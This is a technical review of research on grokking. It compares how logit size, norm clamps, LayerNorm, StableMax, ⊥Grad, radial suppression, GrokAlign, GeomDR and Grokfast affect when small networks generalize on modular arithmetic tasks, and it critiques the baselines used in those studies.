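Large logits may slow learning because they concentrate the gradient on a few training pairs. The gradient from a correctly answered pair shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where the margin m is how far the correct logit lies above the others. A pair with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about 20 times as much gradient as a pair with a margin of 8. If larger logits stretch these margins to 7.5 and 12, the first pair contributes about 90 times as much as the second. Adam can enlarge a small total gradient,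 but it can't restore the balance between training pairs.

Truong also tested whether the repeated rescaling, rather than the norm, caused the slowdown. He copied each network at step 800 and clamped one copy at its current norm and the other at 1.15 times that norm. Both copies were rescaled at every step, but those with the larger norm took 3.4 times as long to generalize.

However, logit size cannot be the whole explanation. Squared-error loss trains each output towards a fixed target value, which keeps the outputs at about the same size, but the same 15% increase in norm still slowed generalization by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Even without the increase, there was a short delay of 925 steps modulo 59 and 250 steps modulo 97. In a transformer without LayerNorm, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 cut the time to generalization from 16,112 steps to 3,462, but the logits were too erratic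 for Truong to calculate what share of the slowdown they explained.

### How much does a clamp gain?

Howe clamped his transformer's norm at 45, close to where ordinary training left it after generalization. All ten runs generalized, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. The fastest seeds reached 22 times and generalized in fewer than 1,000 epochs. These runs also used his contrastive loss, an extra loss that groups hidden vectors by answer, so the experiment did not isolate the clamp's effect.

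Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, supplied the missing comparison by clamping the norm at values from 35 to 70, with and without the extra loss, using three runs per value. At 45, plain cross-entropy training was as fast as training with the extra loss. Howe explicitly corrects the first paper, attributing the speed at this norm to the clamp.

Without the contrastive loss, each increase of 10 in the held norm made generalization about 31 times slower, and at a norm of around 65 no run finished within 50,000 epochs. The true slowdown may be larger, since unfinished runs count as 50,000 epochs. Relative to a norm of 45, a factor of 31 corresponds to an α of about 15.5, close to what Truong and colleagues measured in their transformer. The match may be partly luck, because Howe's best held norm need not equal their critical norm. With the contrastive loss, the same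 increase slowed generalization by a factor of only 1.22.

Setting the norm too low was less risky for plain training. At norms of about 35 to 40, plain training generalized within hundreds of epochs, while the runs with the extra loss stalled. It therefore seems safer to clamp the norm somewhat too low than too high, though the failures at modulus 31 show that some tasks need a minimum norm.

Howe used a weight decay of 1 in his baseline and did not compare the clamp with stronger decay. Given what Truong and colleagues found below the critical norm, a better-tuned decay might account for much of the 8.6. The clamp adds little computation per step, but it needs a target norm, and finding one usually takes at least one earlier run.

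### LayerNorm separates the weights from the outputs

Howe's standard transformer and both of the networks in the delay-law table lack LayerNorm, a layer that most practical transformers contain. It takes a hidden vector h, subtracts the mean μ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation s:

LayerNorm(h) = g · (h − μ)/s + b

Here g and b are the learned scales and offsets for each entry. As with the normalization layers used in re-warming, doubling the weights that produce h leaves the output unchanged, because μ and s double too. Two networks can therefore give identical answers even if their total norms are very different.

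Results from a transformer with LayerNorm complicate any claim that the weight norm sets the delay. Truong and colleagues found that the model's total norm at generalization varied by 15–17% with the amount of training data, while the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Even so, clamping the output matrix above its usual norm slowed generalization by at most a factor of two, and clamping weights before a LayerNorm had a similar effect. The steep law relating norm to delay appeared only after they removed LayerNorm.

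LayerNorm can itself make generalization happen earlier. In the follow-up, Howe found that adding it cut the baseline's median generalization time from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250, and all five runs generalized. He suggests that LayerNorm removes the norm's early overshoot. It also changes the effective learning rate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

His version has no LayerNorm just before the output matrix, so the weights still affect the size of the logits, and clamping the total norm still worked. The position of the LayerNorm matters as much as its presence. A speed-up measured on a network without LayerNorm may also be smaller on a network with it, because the baseline with LayerNorm is already faster.

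### When rounding stops the learning

Large logits can slow learning, and extremely large ones can stop it because of how computers store numbers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

For a training pair whose correct answer is t, the margin is

m = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j)

and the softmax gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is

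1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

In exact arithmetic this gradient gets smaller but never reaches zero. In float32, the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the margin passes 16.6, the computed probability is therefore 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are both 0. With 97 possible answers, this happens when the correct logit is about 21.2 and the others are all 0. The margin limit is about 5.5 in bfloat16 (16-bit) and 36.7 in float64 (64-bit).

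Prieto and colleagues trained feed-forward networks without weight decay on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113. With the larger fractions, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, and it rose higher in float64 than in float32. With 40% of the table, collapse set in before test accuracy improved at all, even in float64. Manually setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. Some runs that "never" generalize without weight decay might therefore have done so if rounding had not cut off their training signal.

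Their remedy is StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

StableMax(z)_c = s(z_c) / Σ_j s(z_j)

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Suppose the correct logit is z and the other 96 are all −z. Ordinary softmax rounds the correct probability to 1 in float32 once z passes about 10.6. At that point StableMax gives only about 58%, and it doesn't round to 1 until z reaches about 40,000.

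With StableMax and no weight decay, networks generalized on three common grokking tasks where the ordinary softmax had left them at chance. Generalization was still delayed. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm. But StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding. It keeps the probabilities further from 0 and 1 long before any rounding occurs, so its success doesn't show that rounding was the only obstacle.

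*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, isolates the effect of rounding better because it keeps the ordinary softmax and computes it more accurately. The code sums the exponentials for the wrong answers separately and uses a standard function that calculates log(1 + x) without first adding x to 1. It then sets the correct logit's gradient to minus the sum of the other logits' gradients, which is its exact mathematical value.

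They compared the two versions over five random seeds. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, both reached 61% test accuracy. The standard version then fell to 23% after a spike in the loss, while the corrected version continued to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, the corrected version generalized faster on all five seeds and reached 100% accuracy, compared with an average of 94% for the standard one. Rounding therefore still does harm with weight decay, but it mostly slows and disturbs generalization rather than preventing it.

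The spikes come from Adam. When every training pair has passed the rounding limit, the gradients nearly vanish and Adam's running average of their squares, v, decays towards zero. If a few pairs then fall back below the limit, their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides them by the tiny √v and takes a huge step.

Barron and colleagues also calculate that the margin settles at about ln(1/ε) when weight decay balances Adam's steps, where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. The default of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, above the float32 limit of 16.6, while 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, below it. With weight decay, raising ε tenfold should therefore avoid the spikes without changing the loss function.

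Large logits slow generalization well before rounding sets in, so rounding does not explain the whole delay. Truong repeated his run at ρ = 1.15 in float64. Neither precision showed any collapse. The model generalized after 12,750 steps in float32 and 12,160 in float64, both more than three times as long as at ρ = 1.

At ρ = 1.25, rounding seems to have helped the network generalize. In float32, 31% of the training pairs had collapsed, and the network generalized after 25,400 steps, but in float64 it had not generalized after 60,000. The spikes that resulted from rounding may have pushed the network out of its memorizing state, though Truong did not test this. The result also casts doubt on the upper end of the delay law. The float32 time agrees with the exponential curve, but the float64 run had not generalized after more than twice the predicted time. The levelling-off at still higher norms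 may also be a rounding effect. Truong now fits the law only up to ρ = 1.15.

### Removing the part of the gradient that only scales the weights

StableMax and the corrected softmax let a network keep learning with large logits. Prieto and colleagues also tried to stop the logits from growing. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the logits by k^L. A network that has fitted its data can lower the loss by scaling up its logits in this way, without changing its answers, which they call naïve loss minimization. They found that after fitting, updates pointed largely in this direction in a transformer and in feed-forward networks with and without biases.

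Their orthogonal-gradient method, ⊥Grad, subtracts the part of the gradient g that lies along the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

Suppose two weights are θ = (3, 4) and their gradient is g = (−1, −2). Then θ·g = −11 and θ·θ = 25, so g⊥ = (0.32, −0.24). The length of g⊥ is only 0.4, compared with 2.24 for the original gradient. Most of the ordinary step would have made the weights larger, and only the small part that comes from g⊥ changes their direction.

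On addition modulo 113, models trained using AdamW with this change generalized quickly, without an initial phase of only fitting the training data. StableMax had made generalization possible, but only after a delay.

For plain gradient descent with small steps, ⊥Grad is almost equivalent to clamping the weights at their current norm. The clamp undoes the outward movement after each step, while ⊥Grad removes it beforehand. The norm still grows slightly under ⊥Grad, because a step perpendicular to θ ends further from the origin. The two methods differ more with Adam, because the final update is no longer exactly perpendicular to the weights if the projection comes before Adam's division by √v.

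⊥Grad does not cap the logits, which can still grow if the weights change direction so that successive layers reinforce one another. It also does not reduce a norm that starts too large, whereas weight decay or a low clamp can. And it removes almost nothing from the gradient of weights that feed directly into a LayerNorm, because scaling those weights does not change the LayerNorm's output, so their gradient is already at right angles to them.

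## Does constraining the hidden representations bring generalization forward?

Weight decay, norm clamps and ⊥Grad all act on the weights. A penalty can instead act on the hidden vectors that the weights produce, or on how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs. Such penalties bring generalization forward in feed-forward networks, but the largest reported speedups were measured against weak baselines, and the gains in transformers are much smaller.

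### Penalizing activations instead of weights

Suppose a hidden unit computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have typical sizes of 3 and 0.1. Weight decay shrinks both weights at the same rate. A penalty on h² averages 9w₁² + 0.01w₂² over the data, so it shrinks w₁ 900 times as fast as an equal w₂. For a whole layer h = Wx, the average of ‖h‖² is the trace of WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Weight decay corresponds to replacing Σ with the identity matrix, so its penalty doesn't depend on the data.

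An activation penalty therefore has no effect on a weight whose input is always zero in training. It also doesn't cap the logits. In a ReLU network without LayerNorm, halving the weights and biases that produce a hidden layer halves the hidden vectors, and doubling the weights applied to them then keeps every logit the same.

### Radial suppression

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, a preprint, add this term to the cross-entropy loss:

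λ · (‖h‖ − √d)² / d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of a hidden vector and d is its number of entries. At d = 512, the target length is about 22.6. A vector twice as long as the target adds λ to the loss at any width. The gradient of this term lies along h, so it changes only the vector's length, and the cross-entropy loss determines its direction. The researchers argue that without this term, cross-entropy training lengthens hidden vectors because longer vectors give larger logits.

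The main test used a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of width 512, trained on half the addition table modulo 97, with five runs per method. A run counted as generalizing once its test accuracy stayed above 90%.

| Method | Mean generalization time (epochs) |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.001 | None within 100,000 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 15,540 |
| Dropout | 22,000 |
| Penalty pulling hidden vectors towards zero length | 15,000 |
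| Radial suppression, λ = 0.05, weight decay 0.001 | 2,460 |

The speed-up over a weight decay of 0.1 is 6.3-fold, and it doesn't depend on a single setting. Across three moduli and training shares from 40% to 60%, it ranged from 4.7-fold to 6.8-fold. With λ from 0.001 to 1, the mean time stayed between 2,460 and 9,900 epochs, still faster than with weight decay. A poor target length slowed the network more than a poor λ did, and at five times √d it needed 12,300 epochs.

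The baseline is the weaker part of the comparison, because a weight decay of 0.1 is low for AdamW on this task. In Truong and colleagues' narrow transformer, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the generalization time by a factor of six, as much as radial suppression does here. The networks differ, so stronger decay might not have matched the penalty here, but it is the obvious baseline to test.

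Some of the numbers also conflict. In a separate comparison with normalization layers, Tiwari and colleagues report 6,167 epochs for what appears to be the same penalized network. That figure would reduce the speed-up to 2.5 times and put the penalty only a little ahead of LayerNorm, which took 8,000 epochs.

In a two-layer transformer, the penalty cut the time to generalization from 8,000 epochs to 5,200, a speed-up of 1.5. They label the 8,000 figure a strong-weight-decay baseline, but report the same mean and spread for a transformer with LayerNorm and no penalty, and for the feed-forward network with LayerNorm. At least one of these entries is probably a mistake. If the transformer figures are right, LayerNorm alone (8,000 epochs) helped more than the penalty alone (14,500 epochs).

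The largest network was a nanoGPT, a small GPT-style transformer, with 10 million parameters. With the penalty, it learned to add three-digit numbers in 9,800 steps instead of 22,500, averaged over three runs. Each step took 9% longer, so learning took 2.3 times fewer steps but was only about 2.1 times faster in time. On Shakespeare text, where there was no grokking delay to remove, the penalty made the validation loss slightly worse (1.608 against 1.585).

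### GrokAlign

The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the matrix J whose entry in row c and column i is the rate at which the logit for answer c changes with the i-th coordinate of x. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the logits are exactly Jx.

Fitting the training data constrains only this product. In the earlier two-weight regression example, fitting left the second weight at its starting value of 3. The Jacobian of that model is its pair of weights, so a penalty on the Jacobian would shrink the second weight, while a penalty on the activation at the training input would not.

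Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, a preprint, proposed such a penalty. In the form used in the group's later work, the loss becomes

L + λ · average of ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries and the average runs over the training inputs. Computing every Jacobian would be expensive, so the method draws a random vector u for each input and uses the squared length of Jᵀu, which equals ‖J‖² on average. This needs only one extra backward pass.

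The name comes from a theorem that if the training inputs can be fitted independently and ‖J‖² is capped, training loss is lowest when every row of J is a multiple of x. For a row of fixed length, the product with x is largest when the row points along x. The group calls a network with this property aligned, and the 2025 paper names alignment as the cause of grokking.

But the theorem concerns training loss, and alignment doesn't guarantee generalization. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, a follow-up preprint by Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), shows why by constructing an aligned network for any training set. Each training example gets its own hidden unit, which is active only near that example. Such a network can fit even random labels, because it memorizes the training data and learns nothing about inputs elsewhere.

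The same preprint compares GrokAlign with ⊥Grad and with Grokfast, which amplifies the slowly varying part of the gradient. Each method had ten runs per task. The table gives the mean number of epochs over the runs that generalized, with the number of those runs in brackets if fewer than ten did.

| Task | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign | GrokAlign's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 148 | 59 (2) | 97 | 1.5 |
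| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9) | 242 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1) | – (0) | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | – (0) | 166 | 1.6 |

In the XOR task, each input has 40,000 entries, the label is the product of the first two, and the rest are noise. For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the networks trained on 1,024 images and started from weights four times the usual size, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. All the networks were feed-forward.

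Of the three methods, only GrokAlign significantly beat the baseline on every task. Its gain on modular addition was small, though, and the network there had a quadratic activation function and already generalized after 265 epochs. ⊥Grad has the fastest mean on XOR only because the mean excludes eight failed runs. It failed on modular addition, whereas Prieto and colleagues succeeded with it on the same kind of task, using a different modulus, activation function and batch size. It didn't help on MNIST either, possibly because it does nothing extra to shrink large starting weights.

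Walker and colleagues also did not tune the methods equally. They kept weight decay fixed within each task, so stronger decay might have narrowed the gap. They chose Grokfast's settings from four combinations on a single seed and used those settings throughout. For GrokAlign, they tried several values of λ and chose a different one for some tasks.

The choice of λ may matter a lot. In the 2025 experiments on MNIST, also with ten runs, GrokAlign reached 85% test accuracy in 7.6 times fewer steps with cross-entropy but only 1.7 times fewer with squared error. The later squared-error runs used a λ 100 times larger and achieved a 6.5-fold speedup, although other settings had also changed. Each GrokAlign step took roughly a sixth longer than an ordinary one, so the 7.6-fold reduction in steps reduced training time by a factor of about 6.4.

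GrokAlign did not speed up grokking on the standard modular-addition transformer. Walker and colleagues found that the penalty kept the embedding from concentrating on a few Fourier frequencies, as the usual solution requires. GrokAlign beat weight decay when they froze the embedding and output matrices. A penalty can therefore lose its benefit if it favours the wrong kind of solution for the task.

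### GeomDR

The third method controls how many directions the hidden vectors use. Take the hidden vectors of one layer for all training examples and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the main directions. The effective dimension is

D = (Σμ)² / Σμ²

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, D is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

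Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, a single-author preprint, penalizes the variance outside the d* strongest directions. The penalty, called GeomDR, is

λ(t) · (μ_{d*+1} + μ_{d*+2} + … + μ_d)

summed over the hidden layers. λ(t) is zero until a chosen start step and then rises smoothly to its full value. The delay lets the network fit its training data first.

Each network in the main comparison was trained five times on 30% of the table. A run succeeded if it held a test accuracy of about 99.9% for 100 steps, and failed runs were counted as using the full training budget. Permutation composition means working out the result of two successive reorderings of five objects.

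| Network and task | Baseline (steps) | Best GeomDR setting (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52.5 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39.4 |
| Feed-forward, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23.5 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 |

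The speed-up of 52.5 is relative to a weight decay of 0.1. Kazanskii also ran the same feed-forward network with a decay of 1. All five runs generalized, and the mean fell to 27,200 steps, which reduces GeomDR's speed-up to 3.9. Even this may overstate the usual gain. The standard deviation was 43,900 steps, more than the mean, so at least one run must have been very slow. If the other four took equally long, they generalized after about 5,000 to 8,000 steps, as early as GeomDR. In that case, GeomDR's advantage might be that it avoids the occasional slow run.

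The headline figures are also best cases. For the feed-forward networks, Kazanskii searched 25 combinations of final strength and ramp length on the same five seeds used for the reported result. On addition, the result held up in ten runs, most with new seeds, at a mean of 7,000 steps. On permutations, the speed-up fell from 23.5-fold to between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold under another schedule, with a final strength of 1 instead of the best value of 33.3. The means under that schedule ranged from 176,500 to 217,200 steps depending on d*, and between one and three of every ten runs failed.

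The start step also mattered. On addition, starting at steps 2,000 and 4,000 gave means of 7,000 and 8,100 steps, compared with 21,900 when starting at step 500 and 25,500 when starting at step 16,000. Very weak penalties had little effect, and overly strong ones could prevent generalization.

The target dimension had less influence on addition in the feed-forward network, whose layers have 128 entries. Runs with targets of 16 and 64 both took about 7,000 steps to generalize, while those with targets of 8 or below took 15,000 to 18,000, with a wide spread. In transformers, a poor target could delay or prevent generalization. A target of 4 halved the time to generalize at a width of 32, but with the same target only two of five runs generalized within 200,000 steps at a width of 64, and only one of five at 128. All the baseline runs at those two widths generalized, after an average of 43,700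 steps at 64 and 58,600 at 128.

GeomDR slows each training step because it computes a covariance matrix and its eigenvalues for every layer. When it used all the training examples for this, each step took about 2.6 times as long as a baseline step. Estimating the covariance from a random quarter of the examples cut this to about 1.2 times without delaying generalization.

### Does the fall in dimension cause generalization?

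In Kazanskii's runs, the effective dimension of the last hidden layer always fell before the network generalized. That order alone is weak evidence that the fall causes generalization. Networks also fit their training data before they grok, and nobody thinks fitting causes the late generalization. Weight decay could compress the hidden vectors early and separately help build the general solution later. The dimension would then fall first in every run even if it had no effect on generalization.

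The baseline runs show that the fall in effective dimension is not enough for generalization. The dimension dropped below half its starting value after about 19,100 steps, but the four successful runs generalized only after 283,400 on average. Kazanskii left the fifth run, which never generalized, out of this analysis of the lag, though that run could best show whether dimension can collapse without generalization following.

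Switching the penalty on and off gives better evidence. Networks that received it at step 16,000 generalized about 9,500 steps later on average, hundreds of thousands of steps before the baseline. The penalty clearly changes when these networks generalize, but it is less clear that it does so through the effective dimension, because shrinking the hidden vectors also lowers the penalty. Halving all the vectors in the earlier example turns variances of 4, 1 and 1 into 1, 0.25 and 0.25. With d* = 2, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.25, but the effective dimension is still 2. LayerNorm limits such shrinking in Kazanskii's networks, though the learned scales of a standard LayerNorm still allow it. Smaller vectors in the last layer produce smaller logits, and Truong's temperature experiments showed that smaller logits speed up generalization on their own.

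Two of GeomDR's results count against lower dimension as the main cause of earlier generalization. The larger targets worked as well on addition despite leaving the effective dimension higher, and forcing wide transformers into few dimensions mostly stopped them from generalizing. Tiwari and colleagues report that radial suppression brought generalization forward while raising the effective rank of the hidden vectors from 135 to 443. The 443 can't be right as they define it, because they measure stable rank over a batch of 256 examples, which can't exceed 256, so this result can't be counted as a third without a corrected figure. They also call their evidence correlational, because the penalty changes vector length, rank and the curvature of the loss together.

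GrokAlign has the most direct evidence that the quantity it controls, the Jacobian norm, affects when networks generalize, because Walker and colleagues moved it in both directions. On MNIST, lowering the norm brought generalization forward, and a reversed penalty that held it high prevented generalization during the run. The size of the logits could explain the result here too, since scaling up the logits scales up the Jacobian equally. The squared-error runs make that explanation less likely, because networks trained with GrokAlign generalized 6.5 times sooner even with the training outputs tied to fixed targets. In those runs the penalty probably worked by removing sensitivity to input directions that the training data leave unconstrained, as in the two-weight example.

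An experiment on GeomDR could separate the effects of dimension and size by holding the total variance fixed while changing the number of directions it is spread across. Another could use Truong's temperature to keep the logits equally large with and without the penalty.

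## Does amplifying the slow part of the gradient work?

Grokfast changes the gradient before it reaches the optimizer, instead of adding a term to the loss as the penalties on hidden representations do. Lee and colleagues start from the observation that in grokking, the training loss falls within a few hundred steps, while the test loss takes tens of thousands. They treat each weight's gradient as a signal over time and suppose that its fast-varying part produces the fit to the training data and its slow-varying part produces generalization. If so, amplifying the slow part should make the model generalize sooner.

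The curves alone don't establish that the slow part of the gradient is what leads to generalization. A gradient can push steadily in a direction that doesn't improve generalization. For example, Prieto and colleagues found that after a model had fit its training data, its updates pointed largely towards scaling up the logits. If that push is steady, Grokfast amplifies it too.

### The filter

The first version of the method, Grokfast-MA, stores the last w gradients and adds a multiple of their average to the current one:

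ĝ_t = g_t + λ · (g_t + g_{t−1} + … + g_{t−w+1}) / w

Here λ is the strength of the amplification, not the weight decay. The optimizer then uses ĝ in place of g. The second version, Grokfast-EMA, replaces the stored gradients with a single exponential average μ:

μ_t = αμ_{t−1} + (1 − α)g_t

ĝ_t = g_t + λμ_t

The printed algorithm starts μ at the network's initial weights. This is probably a slip, because the published code starts it at the first gradient.

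With α = 0.98 and λ = 2, the filter triples a constant gradient, because μ equals g. If the gradient flips between +1 and −1 at every step, μ flips too, but its size is only (1 − α)/(1 + α), or about 0.01, so the filtered gradient has size 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.02. A gradient that completes one cycle every 100 steps grows by a factor of 1.3, and one that takes 1,000 steps grows by a factor of 2.9, so "slow" at these settings means changing over hundreds of steps.

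### How it differs from momentum

Momentum also averages past gradients, but it uses the average as the update. Grokfast adds the average to the current gradient and passes the sum to an optimizer that may have momentum of its own. A gradient's influence halves about every 7 steps in Adam's running average m, with the usual decay factor of 0.9, and about every 34 steps in Grokfast's average at α = 0.98. Adam with Grokfast therefore combines a short-term average with a longer-term one.

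Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier presented a similar combination, the optimizer AdEMAMix, at ICLR 2025. They argue that a single exponential average can't weight the latest gradients heavily and still give meaningful weight to old ones, so AdEMAMix mixes two averages. Lee and colleagues compare their formula to Nesterov's momentum, which also adds an average to the current gradient. They did not test NAdam, the version of Adam with Nesterov's momentum, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain ordinary momentum could have produced.

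Lee and colleagues prove that filtering the gradients has the same effect as filtering the weight updates, provided the optimizer is linear. A linear optimizer and the filter each multiply every frequency in the gradient signal by a fixed factor, so their order doesn't matter. The theorem covers SGD with ordinary or Nesterov momentum. It doesn't cover Adam, which Lee and colleagues used for modular arithmetic, because Adam divides by √v, a quantity that itself depends on the gradients.

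The difference matters because Adam cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient. If a weight's gradient is perfectly steady, Grokfast triples both m and √v, so the step stays the same. If the gradient is instead a steady 1 plus a part that alternates between +5 and −5, √v in plain Adam settles near √(1 + 25) = 5.1, and the weight moves by about 0.20η per step on average, where η is the learning rate. With Grokfast, the steady part is 3 and the alternating part 5.1, so √v is about 5.9 and the weight moves by about 0.51η per step, 2.6 times as fast. Under Adam, therefore, Grokfast speeds up a weight's steady movement only if its gradient is also noisy.

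### The results on modular multiplication

In their main test, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with LayerNorm on multiplication modulo 97, in batches of 512 examples and without weight decay. Without amplification, the network fitted its training data after about 400 steps and reached 95% test accuracy after 39,890. They tried 28 combinations of window and strength, and the best was a window of w = 100 with a strength of λ = 5.

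| Gradient before step 500 | Gradient from step 500 | Generalization time (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 39,890 | 1 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 2,940 | 13.57 |
| Ordinary | Filtered | 1,920 | 20.78 |
| Ordinary | Slow part only | Did not converge | – |

They give one figure per row, so the table doesn't show how much the times vary between random seeds.

The 13.57-fold speed-up is larger than the filter's maximum amplification, which is sixfold at λ = 5. This is possible because generalization time need not be inversely proportional to step size. In Truong and colleagues' runs, doubling the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut generalization time by a factor of three. A higher learning rate would therefore be a useful baseline for Grokfast.

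Starting the Grokfast filter after step 500 worked better than using it throughout, probably because the slow part of the gradient initially drives memorization rather than generalization. While the network still gets most training pairs wrong, the gradient keeps pushing it to memorize them, and Grokfast amplifies that push.

Training on the slow part alone failed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the network needs the fast part as well. The failure could also be due to lag, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The last 100 gradients were computed at weights that are, on average, about 50 steps old, so updates that follow only the average of these gradients correct errors late and can overshoot.

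The two versions differ more in cost than in speed. These measurements include some weight decay in the Grokfast runs, 0.01 for the moving average and 0.005 for the exponential average:

| Method | Generalization time (steps) | Time per step (seconds) | Total time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no decay | 39,890 | 0.15 | 5,984 | 290 |
| Grokfast-MA | 790 | 0.37 | 292 | 458 |
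| Grokfast-EMA | 910 | 0.15 | 137 | 294 |

The moving average stores 100 past gradients and makes each step take 2.4 times as long, so it reduces the number of steps 50-fold but the training time only 20-fold. The exponential average stores only one extra copy of the gradient and is the better choice for most purposes, even though it needs slightly more steps. Lee and colleagues recommend setting its α between 0.8 and 0.99 and its λ between 0.1 and 5.

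They also measured how far the weights moved in five runs with Grokfast and five without, and report that the Grokfast networks ended 16 times closer to their starting point. The published numbers can't be ordinary distances, because the Grokfast distance from start to finish is 35.8, while the distances from the start to the fitted network and from there to the finish add up to only 23.0. The numbers make sense as squared distances, in which case the factor is 4. Part of that difference may come from the baseline having no weight decay and training for longer, to step 300,000.

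### Where the speed-up of 50 comes from

The headline 50.49-fold speedup comes from adding both the filter and weight decay to a baseline that had neither. The filter alone reduced the time from 39,890 steps to 2,940, a factor of 13.57. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 reduced it to 790, a further factor of 3.72.

The size of each factor depends on which change comes first. In *NeuralGrok*, a preprint about a rival method, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) also trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.001 and no filter, the transformer generalized after 1,280 steps. If Lee and colleagues' network would have behaved the same way, weight decay alone accounts for a factor of 31, which leaves about 1.6 for the filter.

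When Lee and colleagues used the same weight decay of 0.01 without the filter, training became unstable. They concluded that the filter and the decay reinforce each other. This is a fair argument for using them together, but it doesn't show that a weaker decay alone would have failed.

The instability may come from plain Adam, which usually adds the weight decay to the gradient before dividing by √v. AdamW was designed to avoid this. Once the network has fitted its data and the loss gradient has nearly vanished, the decay term can dominate the sum, and Adam then enlarges it to steps of about η. At a learning rate of 0.001, this would take a weight of 0.05 to zero in about 50 steps, whereas AdamW with a decay of 1 takes hundreds of steps to halve a weight. A decay of 0.01 in Adam can therefore shrink weights faster than a decay of 1 in AdamW.

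Grokfast would weaken this effect. It amplifies the slow part of the loss gradient up to six times before Adam adds the decay. Because Adam ignores the gradient's overall scale, this is much like leaving the gradient unchanged and dividing the decay by six, from 0.01 to about 0.0017. A baseline with a decay near 0.0017 would test how much of the remaining gain comes from the filter. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account if they used the same form of decay. Their plain networks learned the simpler tasks with a decay of 0.001 but could not fit the training data with 0.01. Grokfast-MA on addition, however, generalized sooner with 0.01 than with 0.001.

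The baseline's weight decay also matters a great deal under AdamW. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained transformers on modular addition and multiplication at once, with three runs per setting. They generalized on addition after an average of 13,333 steps with a decay of 1 and 97,967 steps with a decay of 0.1. They never generalized without decay.

### What other groups measured

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) ran Grokfast with its published code and settings. Their ICLR 2026 paper, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, describes a method that gives every direction of the gradient equal strength. Howe tested Grokfast on addition modulo 97 against AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Zhou and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001 for every method. All results in the table are for the exponential-average version of Grokfast.

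| Study | Task | Baseline's weight decay | Baseline (steps) | Grokfast (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication | None | 39,890 | 910 | 43.8 |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | Multiplication | Original settings | 55,780 | 910 | 61.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Multiplication | 0.001 | 1,280 | 1,400 | 0.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Addition | 0.001 | 1,650 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
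| Zhou and colleagues | Subtraction | 0.001 | 4,330 | 1,340 | 3.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | a² − b | 0.001 | 4,820 | 2,730 | 1.8 |
| Howe | Addition | 1 (AdamW) | 19,950 | 16,150 | 1.3 |

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob reproduced the original experiment. Grokfast took 910 steps in both studies, and the speed-up rose from 44 times to 61 only because their baseline was slower. Their replication doesn't show whether the original baseline was fair, since it repeats the same comparison with the same settings. They also found that Grokfast slowed each step more than Lee and colleagues had measured, from 93 to 125 milliseconds, so the speed-up in time was 45.6 times.

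In Zhou and colleagues' runs, most of Grokfast's advantage disappears because the baseline is so much faster. On multiplication, Grokfast-EMA was slightly slower than ordinary training, and Grokfast-MA was slightly faster, at 1,150 steps. The table shows gains on subtraction and a² − b, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between seeds. Zhou and colleagues used Grokfast's recommended settings and found it sensitive to them, so tuning them for each task might have helped.

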